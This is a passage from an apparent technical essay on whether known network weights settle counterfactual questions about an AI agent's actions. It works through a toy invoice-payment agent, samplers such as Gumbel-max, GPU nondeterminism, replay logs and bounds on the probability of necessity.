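Questions about averages take more passes, but still a feasible number. Asiaee uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, to work out how many runs are enough. To estimate the share of requests an agent would pay, accurate to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, takes n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) randomly chosen requests. For an error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence, that is about 18,400 requests, regardless of the size of the network or the number of possible inputs. At 0.14 seconds each, they would take about 43 minutes.

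However, the requests have to be a random sample of those the agent will actually receive, and the weights do not determine what it will receive. With the same weights, the small network would immediately pay 60% of requests in a company where 60% are for low amounts from known senders, and 20% in a company where 20% are.

### Inputs that depend on one another

The network's own SCM lets us change one input and keep the others fixed, but in the outside world, changing one may change others. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose network predicts whether loan applicants will default. One applicant has a high income, high expenses, a negative cash flow, no unsecured debt and no guarantor. The network gives this applicant a risk score of 0.66, and the bank treats scores of 0.5 or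 higher as high risk.

Suppose a bank wants to know whether an applicant would have been a high risk with a lower income. In the SCM that Strobel and colleagues use for applicants, this person's expenses are high because of the high income. With a lower income the expenses would have been low too, so the bank should change both inputs before running the network, although it would be simpler to change only the income and leave the other four inputs alone. The network can compute a score for either version of the applicant. To decide which version answers the question, the bank needs a causal model of its applicants, which Strobel and colleagues assume it has.

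They also tested how much this matters in a case study of a US programme that helps people on low incomes buy food. For each prediction, they searched for the smallest sets of inputs that caused it. When they ignored the dependencies between inputs, the median number of causes more than doubled, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious according to their SCM.

The dependencies don't matter when the network gives the same answer in every version. Suppose the company wants to know whether its small network would have paid if the sender had been unknown. An unknown sender might have requested a different amount. But the network's output for unknown senders is "ask" at both low and high amounts, so it would not have paid.

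### Comparison with brains

Geiger and colleagues contrast neural networks with weather, brains and economies, whose smallest parts nobody can measure or manipulate with the same precision. Brains are an especially useful comparison because they also consist of connected neurons. Anyone with a network's weights can look up the strength of every connection and repeat a run exactly, but neuroscientists can do neither with a brain.

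Researchers can now use electron microscopes to make a connectome, a map of every connection in a neural circuit or even an entire nervous system. But as *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* points out, no method yet measures how all the neurons and synapses (the junctions between neurons) in the same circuit behave over time. *Connectomes*, a review of the field, lists what researchers must add to a connectome to simulate a brain. They infer whether a connection excites or inhibits its target from the chemical the neuron probably releases, and they estimate the connection's strength from the number of synapses. Mistakes about the chemical carry over into the simulation, and nobody knows exactly how strength depends on the number of synapses.

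In the payment network, changing the signs or sizes of the weights can change what the agent does without changing the wiring diagram. Both inputs connect to both hidden neurons, and both hidden neurons connect to the output. If we reverse the signs of the last two connections, so that z = −2h₁ + h₂ − 0.5, the agent pays high amounts to known senders and asks about everything else. If we keep the original signs but reduce the weight on h₁ from 2 to 0.4, the agent never pays immediately.

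Experiments on brains are also hard to repeat. A brain's connections change with experience, and its chemistry alters how its neurons respond. A neuroscientist who shows an animal a second picture learns how it responds after seeing the first, which may differ from how it would have responded to the second picture alone. With an artificial network, a researcher can reload the same weights and supply the second input without any effect from the first. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) likewise contrasts brains, which are noisy and difficult to access, with artificial systems that offer "perfect access to every computation".

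Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare a researcher who has a network's weights to a physicist who could see and move every atom. They add that this researcher may still not understand the network. Someone can know every multiplication without knowing why the network handles new cases as it does. This seriously limits attempts to predict the network's behaviour without running it, or to summarise that behaviour over many inputs. But it does not prevent the researcher from answering a counterfactual question about a single recorded input, because running a forward pass does not require understanding the network.

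### Networks that imitate other systems

Engineers also train neural networks to imitate other systems, such as a market, a patient or road traffic. The weights of such a network determine what the network would do, but knowing them isn't enough to tell whether the imitated system would do the same.

*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) makes this distinction precise. It defines a neural causal model as an SCM in which each function is a neural network and each exogenous variable is a random number between 0 and 1. The paper proves that for any SCM whose variables take finitely many values, some neural causal model gives the same answers to all questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. It also proves that the Causal Hierarchy Theorem still applies, so a neural causal model trained to match a system perfectly at one of these levels is almost never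 guaranteed to be right about the next.

For example, an analyst could train a neural causal model on the company's original ledger and both its trials. These data fit two explanations equally well. Either the staff miss some frauds, or asking causes late fees. Some settings of the model's weights reproduce the first explanation and some the second. After training, the analyst can compute the model's exact probability that asking would have prevented the loss on the morning of the fraud. That probability might be anywhere from 0.6 to 1, and it would describe the analyst's model rather than the company.

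Assumptions about the company might help the analyst. Xia and colleagues build a causal diagram, which shows what variables may affect others, into the structure of the neural causal model. For questions about interventions, their algorithm determines whether the diagram and the observational data together fix the answer, and estimates it if they do. The answer is only as reliable as the diagram, which comes from knowledge of the company rather than from the weights.

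The medical AI also involves two SCMs. Bellot and colleagues distinguish the AI's world model from the SCM of the actual patients, and note that the two need not match. In their example, the patients follow model A. If the AI's choices follow model B, investigators with its weights will find that it chooses treatment 0 for a patient who takes the second drug, although treatment 1 works for four times as many such patients. The investigators can be certain of the AI's choice, but they need to know something about the patients to discover that it is the wrong one.

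## What must be known besides the weights

The small payment network always makes the same decision on the same request, but most language models use a sampler, so their weights determine only the probability of each output. Someone who has the weights still needs to know how the sampler works, exactly what input the network received, and what hardware and software it ran on.

### The random draw

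Suppose the company adds a sampler to its small network. The agent now pays with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the logistic function of the score z, instead of paying whenever z is above 0. When a known sender requests a low amount, z is 1.5 and the agent pays with probability 0.818. For a high amount, z is −1.5 and the probability is 0.182. The agent received a request for a low amount and paid it. Would it have paid if the amount had been high?

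The weights give the probability that the agent pays each amount, but we also need to know how many of the sampler's possible draws would lead it to pay both. Of these draws, 81.8% lead the agent to pay a low amount and 18.2% lead it to pay a high one. If every draw that leads it to pay the high amount also leads it to pay the low one, then an agent that paid the low amount would have had a 0.182/0.818, or 0.223, chance of paying the high one. If no draw leads it to pay both, which is possible because the two shares add up to exactly 100%, the chance is 0. The weights therefore allow any answer from 0 to 0.223.

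Simple programs produce both the highest and the lowest possible chance that an agent that paid a low amount would also have paid a high one. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a sampler that divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per option, each as long as that option's probability, then draws a number and picks the option whose segment contains it. If paying always has the first segment, the agent pays a low amount when the number is below 0.818 and a high amount when it is below 0.182. An agent that paid the low amount would then have a 0.223 chance of paying the high amount on the same number.

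Now suppose the program gives the first segment to whichever option is more probable. Numbers below 0.818 then make the agent pay a low amount but ask about a high one, so an agent that paid the low amount would certainly have asked about the high one. A programmer could easily write such a sampler, since top-p sampling, a common method that excludes the least likely options, starts by sorting them all by probability.

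In a fresh draw for the high amount, the agent pays with probability 0.182, its general rate for such requests. That is also the answer to the single-case question only if the sampler uses unrelated noise for each possible input. The answer of about 0.22 for the company's original agent also depended on its sampler. Other samplers with the same probabilities, 0.9 and 0.2, could give an answer as low as 0.11.

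### Gumbel-max sampling

A language model writes one token at a time. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the sampler picks a token, and the network then reads the text with that token added. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that most modern programs for running language models pick the token with the Gumbel-max method, because it is efficient on GPUs (the chips that run most large networks). The sampler adds a separate random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, and the sampler can produce each one by drawing u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing −ln(−ln u). With this distribution, the sampler picks each token exactly as often as its probability requires.

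For the payment agent, we can give paying a score of z and asking a score of 0. Suppose the random numbers are 0.37 for paying and 0.67 for asking. With a low amount, paying totals 1.87, so the agent pays. With a high amount and the same random numbers, paying totals −1.13, so the agent asks. With only two options, only the difference between the random numbers matters, and the method works like a single threshold. It therefore gives the upper extreme, 0.223.

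Samplers can differ in other ways when there are more options. Suppose the agent can also reject a request. It had a 10% chance of rejecting one, a 30% chance of asking about it and a 60% chance of paying it, and it paid. With a different wording, the chances would have been 40%, 20% and 40%. Under either sampler, the agent would have paid the reworded request with probability 2/3. Otherwise, it would have asked about the request if the sampler uses segments in that order, or rejected it if the sampler uses Gumbel-max.

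Gumbel-max has a property called counterfactual stability, which means it switches from the actual output to another only if the other's probability has risen relative to that of the actual output. Paying is twice as likely as asking under both wordings, so a draw that made the agent pay under one wording would not have made it ask under the other.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes stability as appealing but cites an objection that it suits only some applications. The objection matters when someone chooses a sampler to model something unknown, such as a patient's response to a drug. But if the company's software uses Gumbel-max, stability is a consequence of the code.

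### Storing the noise or inferring it

Chatzi and colleagues treat a language model as a structural causal model in which the network and the sampler are separate functions. They point out that the counterfactual text may be non-identifiable if the sampler isn't specified. When the sampler and the noise are both known, only one counterfactual text is possible.

Gumbel-max uses one random number for every token in the vocabulary at every step, so storing the noise for a 500-token reply with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would take 64 million numbers. Chatzi and colleagues instead store the state of the random number generator at each step, from which a program can regenerate the noise. They count 16 integers per state in PyTorch, a common programming library, or 8,000 for the whole reply. Reusing only the original seed (the generator's starting value) isn't enough to regenerate a text from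 the middle, because the generator would begin again with the draws for the first few tokens.

They tested the method on two models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. In one example, Llama had written a story about a Captain Lyra who searches for a magical island. They changed her name to Maeve and regenerated everything after the first sentence. With fresh noise, the new story diverged from the original after a few words. Reusing the original noise kept the story the same for longer, but the ending still changed, with Maeve getting back her lost love instead of losing everything as Lyra does. The new name had changed the network's probabilities enough to alter later tokens.

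They also took replies to 2,000 prompts and replaced one token in each, once in the first half and once in the second. For both models, the rest of the reply was closer to the original when it was generated with the old noise than with fresh noise.

Keeping the noise can also reveal effects that averages hide. When Chatzi and colleagues had Llama invent people for a census, the men and women had the same median income. But when they changed each person's sex and kept the noise, most of the men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most of the women's stayed the same or rose.

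If nobody stored the noise, one can still infer something about it from the output. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes how to do this for text from a Gumbel-max sampler. For each token in the text, the method draws a plausible winning total of score and noise, draws lower totals for every other token in the vocabulary, and subtracts the network's scores to get the noise. It then runs a changed network with this noise. For the payment agent, the method would yield many pairs of random numbers that make it pay a low amount, and 22.3% of those pairs would also make it pay a high one.

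Ravfogel and colleagues used this method to study changes to a network's weights. In one experiment, they edited GPT2-XL, an older language model, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. They took 75 sentences in which the original model had put it in Paris and regenerated them with the edited weights and the inferred noise. Only 54.6% of the new sentences put the museum in Rome, while the others still mentioned Paris. The edit also changed 10–15% of the text in Wikipedia sentences that had nothing to do with the Louvre.

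They accept that other samplers would fit the same probabilities, and justify their choice of Gumbel noise by its long use in models of decision-making. For a system that really uses Gumbel-max, no such justification is necessary. How much the company can find out therefore depends on its records:

| What the company knows, besides the weights and the input | Chance that the agent would have paid a high amount |
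|---|---|
| Sampler's code and its random draw | 0 or 1 |
| Gumbel-max sampler, but not the draw | 0.223 |
| Sampler that puts the likelier option first, but not the draw | 0 |
| Nothing about the sampler except the probabilities | Anywhere from 0 to 0.223 |

### Tokens and their meanings

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, argue that reusing the noise for each token is often inadequate for agents. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear in the woods and chooses option 2, which is to hide. They ask what the agent would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. The noise that favoured the token "2" in the woods also favours it in the jungle, so the cautious agent becomes more likely to act recklessly. In open-ended text, by contrast, reusing the noise preserves little or nothing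 of what the agent meant.

One method describes each action by a feature that matters to the user, such as whether it is cautious. It infers noise for that feature instead of for the tokens, predicts the feature's value in the new situation, and then chooses among actions that have that value. The method needs only samples of the agent's output, so it works without the weights.

They tested it on 250 short biographies written by GPT2-XL, altering the network's activations to make the subjects female instead of male. The subject's most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with token noise, but in only 4% with their method. In a similar test with Reddit comments, where they changed the last token of the prompt, the most likely emotion changed in 32% of cases with token noise and 2% with theirs.

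These results show that Pona and colleagues' method keeps the chosen feature constant, as intended, but not that it better predicts what the agent would have done. If the game's software uses Gumbel-max and has stored its noise, and that noise gives "2" the highest total in the jungle, the agent would have faced the lion. The method deliberately overrides the mechanism that picks the tokens. It is more useful when the language model stands in for something else, such as a person in a simulation, whose choices don't depend on how the options are numbered.

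### Arithmetic that depends on the server

The same weights and the same input can produce different text even with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and uses no random numbers. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. The next number above 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If either small number is added to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and so does the final total.

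The order of additions depends on what other requests the server is handling, because servers process requests from many users together in batches. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that with a single request, a GPU may split a long sum between two processors and compute (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, each processor already has enough work, so it computes a + b + c + d from left to right.

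In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that outputs vary mainly because the order of additions changes with batch size. They ran the same prompt 1,000 times with greedy decoding on a model with 235 billion weights and got 80 different replies. When they kept the order the same for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

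Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With greedy decoding in BF16, one model's accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. Both variations disappeared on that test with 32-bit numbers.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared the text that models produced on three types of GPU. For 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and the test, the text differed between at least two of the types. Even on the same GPU, up to 25% of pairs of runs produced different text because their batches differed.

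Rounding changes a token only when the two best tokens have almost equal scores. Cooper and colleagues found that switching GPUs typically moved the gap between the top two scores by 0.063. The small payment network's score of 1.5 is the gap between paying and asking, so a shift of 0.063 would not change its greedy decision. But with middling values from their measurements, each token in a longer text has about a 0.3% chance of changing, which gives about a 61% chance of at least one change over 300 tokens. After one token changes, the later ones can change too, because the network computes them from a different text.

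This does not make the network random. The additions generally happen in a definite order, given the hardware, the software and the shape of the batch. On a shared server, however, the exogenous variables include other people's requests, which an investigator is unlikely to have a record of.

Engineers can remove this dependence at some loss of speed. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of additions in the calculations that make up most of a network's work. This eliminated the differences between GPUs in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, and in the other only one problem still differed. Zhao and colleagues report that existing fixed-order routines increased the time for one step of generation from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. Their own system, which fills every batch up to the same size during generation, takes 32.6 milliseconds. It guarantees identical output only when the weights,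 settings, hardware and software are the same.

*EigenAI* (2026) reports that all 10,000 runs in a test on two servers with the same type of GPU matched to the last bit. On a different type of GPU, the scores differed by about one part in ten million. Changing the number format can also alter the text. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a remedy that reduces such differences but does not guarantee identical outputs.

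Without these measures, a replay can still come close to the original output. When Karvonen and colleagues reran the sampler with the original seed and gave the network the original text up to each token, the next token was the same more than 98% of the time.

### Prompts, memory, tools and updates

The network's input includes much more than the user's message. The developer's software usually adds a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the message), earlier conversation, notes from the agent's memory, documents the agent has looked up and descriptions of its tools. If a replay omits any of these, the network runs on a different input.

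Small differences are easy to miss. Llama 3.2's standard system prompt contains the current date, which changed when a comparison by Cooper and colleagues ran past midnight. Up to 37.6% of prompts then produced different text on different GPUs, though none would have if the date had stayed the same. They could have mistaken this for a hardware effect, so they fixed the date in all their reported tests.

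For the payment agent, the input x₁ depends on whether the sender is in the company's records. Suppose the fraudster was in the records when the agent paid, and the company deleted the entry afterwards. If investigators rerun the request with the current records, x₁ is 0 instead of 1. The score falls from 1.5 to −0.5, and the probability of paying falls from 0.818 to 0.378. They would conclude that the payment was an unlikely accident, although the agent pays most such requests when the sender is in the records.

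Tools supply further inputs while the agent is running, such as the result of a database search. Hydari and Iqbal recommend replaying recorded results instead of calling the tools again, since a web page or database may have changed. This works as long as the agent makes the same calls as before. If a changed input leads the agent to make a new call, the log contains no result for that call.

The software around the network can also change without notice. Karvonen and colleagues mention a comparison of companies that offered the same model, Kimi K2, in which some versions were only 61–72% similar to a reference version in their use of tools. They also describe a fault in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the sampler from picking the most likely tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English prompts. An investigator who reruns a request from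 that period with the correct sampler would not reproduce what the system did, even with the right weights.

A provider may also replace the weights and keep the model's name. The investigator then has a complete causal model of the wrong network.

### If the network had been trained differently

People also ask whether a system would have caused harm if its developers had trained it differently, for example without a certain set of data. Answering this requires a larger structural causal model (SCM) than the network's own, one that includes the training that produced the weights. The weights that different training would have produced cannot be worked out from the final weights alone.

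Two different training histories could have produced the same small payment network, in which the weight on h₁ is 2. In one, the weight was 0.2 before the company trained the network on one supplier's invoices, which raised it by 1.8. Without those invoices, a known sender's request for a low amount would have given z = 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the original version without a sampler would have asked. In the other, the weight started at 1.8 and the invoices raised it by only 0.2. Without them, z would have been 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3, and the agent would still have paid.

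To find out, the company has to repeat the training without the invoices and keep everything else the same. This requires the initial weights, the rest of the data and its order, the training program and its settings, and the random draws. If the company uses new random draws, it learns only how such training turns out on average. Repeating the training of a large model can cost about as much as the original training.

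The arithmetic also matters, because small rounding differences early in training can affect everything that follows. In reinforcement learning, training strengthens the network's outputs that receive a high reward, so rounding differences can change the examples the network learns from. Engineers have recently begun to make this kind of training exactly repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on the work at Thinking Machines Lab, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that fully reproducible reinforcement learning has been achieved. But if people judged the outputs during training, a changed run would produce outputs that nobody has judged, and no program can reproduce how those people would have judged them.

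Some questions about training are easier to answer because the alternative weights already exist. Ravfogel and colleagues compared Llama 3 before and after its developers trained it to follow instructions. The earlier version wrote that a man named Ahmed Hosny was a weightlifter. With the same inferred noise, the later version wrote that he was a squash player. A company that saves its network's weights at several stages of training can likewise find out what each version would have done on a recorded request.

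### What a log must contain

Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging an agent's whole run instead of only its final answer. For an exact replay, the log must contain:

- **The network:** the exact weights, or a digital fingerprint that identifies a stored copy, and the number format.
- **The input:** every token the network received at each step, including the system prompt, the date, the conversation, and any notes or documents the software added.
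- **The sampler:** its code and settings, and the state of the random number generator at each token. A seed is enough if one can work out which draws belong to which token.
- **The arithmetic:** the type and number of GPUs, the software versions, and the size and layout of each batch. If the software makes the order of additions independent of the batch, the log can leave out the batches.
- **The agent's other software:** the code that turns text into actions, the contents of the agent's memory, and any retries, time limits or safety checks that affected the run.
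- **The outside world:** every tool result and human reply, in order, with the time it arrived.
- **The training run, for questions about different training:** the initial weights, the data and its order, the program and settings, the random draws, and all feedback.

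## Why the environment leaves counterfactuals undetermined

If the company has the weights and a complete log, it can replay the agent exactly and find out what the agent would have done with any other request. But it can't replay the senders, the banks or its own staff. Once the agent has paid an invoice, nobody can rerun events to see what would have happened if the agent had asked first.

Even if the company had enough data to know the exact probability of every result of every action, it often couldn't work out what would have happened on a single occasion. This is the strongest reason to think that, once people can replay an AI system, the remaining uncertainty lies in its environment.

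### Two environments that no experiment can tell apart

Let A be 1 if the agent pays at once and 0 if it asks, and let L be 1 if the company loses money. V is a hidden fair coin, which the agent can neither see nor influence. The company may be in either of two environments:

- L = V
- L = V xor A, which means that L is 1 if exactly one of V and A is 1

Where L = V, the losses might come from suppliers who go bankrupt before they deliver, whatever the agent does. Where L = V xor A, the bills might be in a foreign currency, and asking might delay payment by a day. The company then loses money by paying at once if the currency is about to fall (V = 0), or by waiting if it is about to rise (V = 1).

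In both environments, the company loses money half the time if the agent always pays, always asks, or follows any other rule that doesn't depend on V. No trial, however long, can tell the environments apart. But suppose the agent paid and the company lost money. Asking would have made no difference if L = V, but it would have prevented the loss if L = V xor A. The same is true of every other combination of action and result: changing the action would have changed the result only if L = V xor A. If the world follows one equation on some occasions and the other on the rest, the probability that asking would have helped can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

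Ibeling and Icard's two coins have the same structure, but here the AI system can be fully known. The company may have read every weight of the network that produces A, and the weights don't appear in either equation for L.

A record of V would solve the problem. The company could look up what happened to the currency overnight, because exchange rates are public, but it can't look up how a member of staff would have answered a question the agent never asked.

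One more experiment would also settle the matter if the company could run it with the same V. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that uses such experiments to choose between models that fit the same observations. It intervenes on the true system wherever the remaining models disagree, and discards the models that turn out wrong. The researchers tested it on networks that classify images of coloured digits, which might rely on either the shape of a digit or its colour. On average, 13.6 edits to an image were enough to establish how a network would respond to all the edits they allowed. The procedure needs the exogenous variables to stay the same from one experiment to the next. A researcher testing a network can ensure this by supplying the same image again, but the company can't,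 because every new invoice comes with a new V.

### When every probability is known

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a common way to describe an agent's environment using a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows that even a fully specified MDP does not determine counterfactuals, because many structural causal models (SCMs) produce the same probabilities but can imply different counterfactuals.

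In one example, action a leads to states 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2. A different action, a′, leads to them with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The agent took action a and reached state 2, and the question is which state a′ would have led to.

Suppose the environment picks the next state with a random number between 0 and 1 and one segment per state, like the simplest sampler in the previous section. The table shows the segments for two possible orders of the states:

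| Next state | Probability under a / a′ | Order 1, 2, 3, 4: segment under a / a′ | Order 1, 2, 4, 3: segment under a / a′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 / 0 | 0–0.25 / none | 0–0.25 / none |
| 2 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.25–0.5 / 0–0.25 | 0.25–0.5 / 0–0.25 |
| 3 | 0.3 / 0.25 | 0.5–0.8 / 0.25–0.5 | 0.7–1 / 0.75–1 |
| 4 | 0.2 / 0.5 | 0.8–1 / 0.5–1 | 0.5–0.7 / 0.25–0.75 |

In both orders, reaching state 2 means the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under a′, the same number would certainly have led to state 3 with the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and to state 4 with the order 1, 2, 4, 3. No data can show which order is right, because both give the same probabilities for each action.

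The company faced the same problem with its agent's sampler, but it could read the sampler's code, whereas an accounts department or a patient's body has no such code.

State 3 is an odd answer, since a′ makes state 3 less likely than a does and leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag introduced counterfactual stability to exclude such answers. It rules out state 3 but allows states 2 and 4. They also proposed modeling environments with Gumbel-max, which satisfies the condition and would give a 77% chance of state 2 and a 23% chance of state 4. However, they acknowledge that data can't distinguish Gumbel-max from any other mechanism with the same probabilities.

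### Bounds on the probability of necessity

The available data can often at least narrow the range of answers. After a loss, the company wants to know the probability that the loss would have been avoided if the agent had asked instead of paying. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) calls this the probability of necessity (PN), which is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the action, given that both occurred.

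Suppose the company loses money 30% of the time when the agent pays and 10% of the time when it asks, and that no hidden factor influences both the action and the loss. We can divide all occasions into four groups:

- a share b, on which the company loses money only if the agent pays
- a share h, on which it loses money only if the agent asks
- a share d, on which it loses money either way
- the rest, on which it loses nothing either way

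The loss rates give b + d = 0.3 and h + d = 0.1. Of the losses after paying, PN is the share that asking would have prevented, which is b/0.3. The second equation limits d to between 0 and 0.1, so b is between 0.2 and 0.3, and PN is between 2/3 and 1.

For a loss rate of p when the agent pays and q when it asks, the general bounds are:

max(0, p − q)/p ≤ PN ≤ min(p, 1 − q)/p

If both loss rates are 0.5, PN can be anything from 0 to 1. It is 0 in the environment L = V and 1 in the environment L = V xor A. Tian and Pearl show that these bounds are the tightest possible without further assumptions.

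The lower bound implies that if an exposure more than doubles the risk of an injury, PN is above one half, so the injury would probably not have happened without the exposure. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used this doubling as a criterion for responsibility. The criterion is conservative, since PN can be above one half even if the risk rises by less.

At either amount, the original payment agent's loss rate when it asks is 40% of its rate when it pays, so PN is between 0.6 and 1. The two competing explanations of the company's data, that staff miss some frauds or that asking causes late fees, gave these same two endpoints.

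The same gap in knowledge can matter to someone choosing a policy. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) describes two groups of patients in which 40% would survive without a treatment and 60% with it. In one group, the treatment saves 20% of patients and kills no one. In the other, it saves 50% and kills 30%. A perfect randomised trial would give identical results in both groups, because it measures how many patients survive with the treatment and how many survive without it, but not how many would survive only with it or only without it.

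### Why data cannot confirm monotonicity

A further assumption, monotonicity, can narrow the range to a single number. It means that changing the action in one direction never changes the outcome in the opposite direction. For the agent, this would mean that paying never prevents a loss that asking would have caused, so the share h would be zero. With loss rates of 0.3 and 0.1, d must then be 0.1 and b 0.2, so PN is exactly 2/3. If both loss rates are 0.5, PN is 0, because monotonicity excludes L = V xor A.

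Data can sometimes refute monotonicity. If paying never prevents a loss, then the company's normal loss rate, when the agent sometimes pays and sometimes asks, must lie between the rate when it always asks and the rate when it always pays. If the normal rate were 3% and the rate for always asking were 4%, this would show that the agent avoids some losses by paying.

Passing this test does not confirm the assumption. The company normally loses money on about 5.6% of requests, which is between the 4% for always asking and the 10% for always paying. But the explanation with late fees fits these figures exactly and violates monotonicity, since the company would have avoided the fees by paying at once. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) notes that in medical treatment, too, once the overall rates satisfy the constraint, the data usually contain nothing further to show whether monotonicity holds.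 Oberst and Sontag call the assumption "plausible (though untestable)". To justify it, the company would have to know something about its business, for example that none of its suppliers charges late fees.

Outcomes with more than two values need other assumptions. For the size of a loss, one option is rank preservation, described by Wu and Wang. Under this assumption, an occasion that would rank at the 70th percentile of losses if the agent paid would also rank at the 70th percentile if it asked. Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, look for assumptions strong enough to fix the answer to every counterfactual question about a system. Knowing the causal diagram and all the probabilities is not enough in general, and the assumptions they find also restrict how the hidden noise acts on each variable.

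We also can't determine the counterfactual by recovering the noise from the record, because we don't know which equation is right. In both environments above, someone who knew the equation could work out V from A and L. But when the agent paid and the company lost money, V was 1 if L = V and 0 if L = V xor A.

### If the environment is truly random

Perhaps the member of staff's reply would have been a matter of chance, so that there was no fact about what it would have been. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) studies models in which an outcome can remain random even when all its causes are fixed. If there are no hidden causes, PN in such a model is a single number, the probability of avoiding a loss when the agent asks. If the loss rate is 0.3 when the agent doesn't ask and 0.1 when it does, PN is 0.9. If both rates are 0.5, PN is 0.5.

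This answer assumes that the model leaves out no causes, and the error can be serious if it does. When the company loses money on a request for a low amount, the loss shows that the sender was a fraudster. If the staff catch 60% of frauds, the probability that asking would have prevented the loss is therefore 60%, even if their performance on a given morning is a matter of chance. Treating losses as pure chance would put that probability at 99%, because the company loses money on only about 0.9% of low-amount requests when the agent asks.

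Watson and Beckers prove that randomness alone does not narrow the bounds when there may be hidden causes of both the action and the outcome, but it does allow new kinds of assumption. Suppose the chance of a loss is between 5% and 95% for either action, whatever the hidden causes are. If the hidden causes don't influence the agent's choice, their approach narrows the range for PN from 0.67–1 to 0.79–0.94 when the loss rates are 0.3 and 0.1. When both rates are 0.5, PN could still be anywhere from about 0.10 to 0.90.

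### What known weights contribute

The weights help the company learn about the environment from its log, even though they do not appear in the environment's equations. Suppose a human clerk had handled the payments and paid at once when a caller sounded familiar. If nobody recorded the calls, a hidden factor would have influenced both the clerk's decisions and the losses. Tian and Pearl show that, given only a ledger of actions and outcomes, PN could then be anything from 0 to 1.

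The company can rule out such a factor for the payment agent if it has logged all the inputs and the sampler's random draw is independent of everything in the environment. For a given input, only the draw then determines whether the agent pays or asks, as in a randomised trial. The company can also compute the exact probability of each action from the weights and the sampler's code.

These probabilities are enough to calculate average effects from the ledger. Out of a thousand requests, the agent paid 9 fraudulent ones for low amounts, where it pays with probability 0.9, and 18 for high amounts, where it pays with probability 0.2. Each loss also represents similar requests where the agent happened to ask instead of paying, so we divide the number of losses by the probability of paying. This gives 9/0.9 + 18/0.2 = 100 losses per thousand requests if the agent always paid.

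When the agent asked, the company lost money on an average of 0.4 requests for low amounts and 28.8 for high ones. Dividing each number by the probability of asking gives 0.4/0.1 + 28.8/0.8 = 40 losses per thousand if the agent always asked. In the raw ledger, asking looked slightly worse than paying. The corrected loss rates are 10% for always paying and 4% for always asking, the same as in the company's two trials, and the company can calculate them without running those trials.

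The method requires that both actions have some chance of being taken on each kind of request, a condition that Wu and Wang call overlap. The small payment network without a sampler never pays a high amount, so its log doesn't show what happens when an agent pays one. Rare actions are also a problem, because if the agent pays a certain kind of request once in a thousand times, each loss counts as a thousand and the estimate depends heavily on luck.

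Estimates of how well a new policy would perform can be wrong when the records omit information the old policy had. Oberst and Sontag showed this by simulating patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They generated records of 1,000 patients treated under a good policy that had access to each patient's full condition. Then they removed blood sugar and diabetes from the records and trained a new policy on what remained. The new policy was worse than the old one, but two standard methods for estimating average results from such records rated it better.

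Their own method used Gumbel-max to estimate what would have happened to each patient. It was just as optimistic overall, but it let them pick out the 10% of cases in which a patient had died but would supposedly have lived under the new policy. In one of these, the full record showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low.

Knowing the weights therefore helps a good deal with questions about averages. For the single-case question about the lost payment, it raises the lower bound on PN from 0 to 0.6. Where PN falls between 0.6 and 1 depends on the staff and the suppliers, and studying the network further would not narrow that range.

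### Bounds for longer processes

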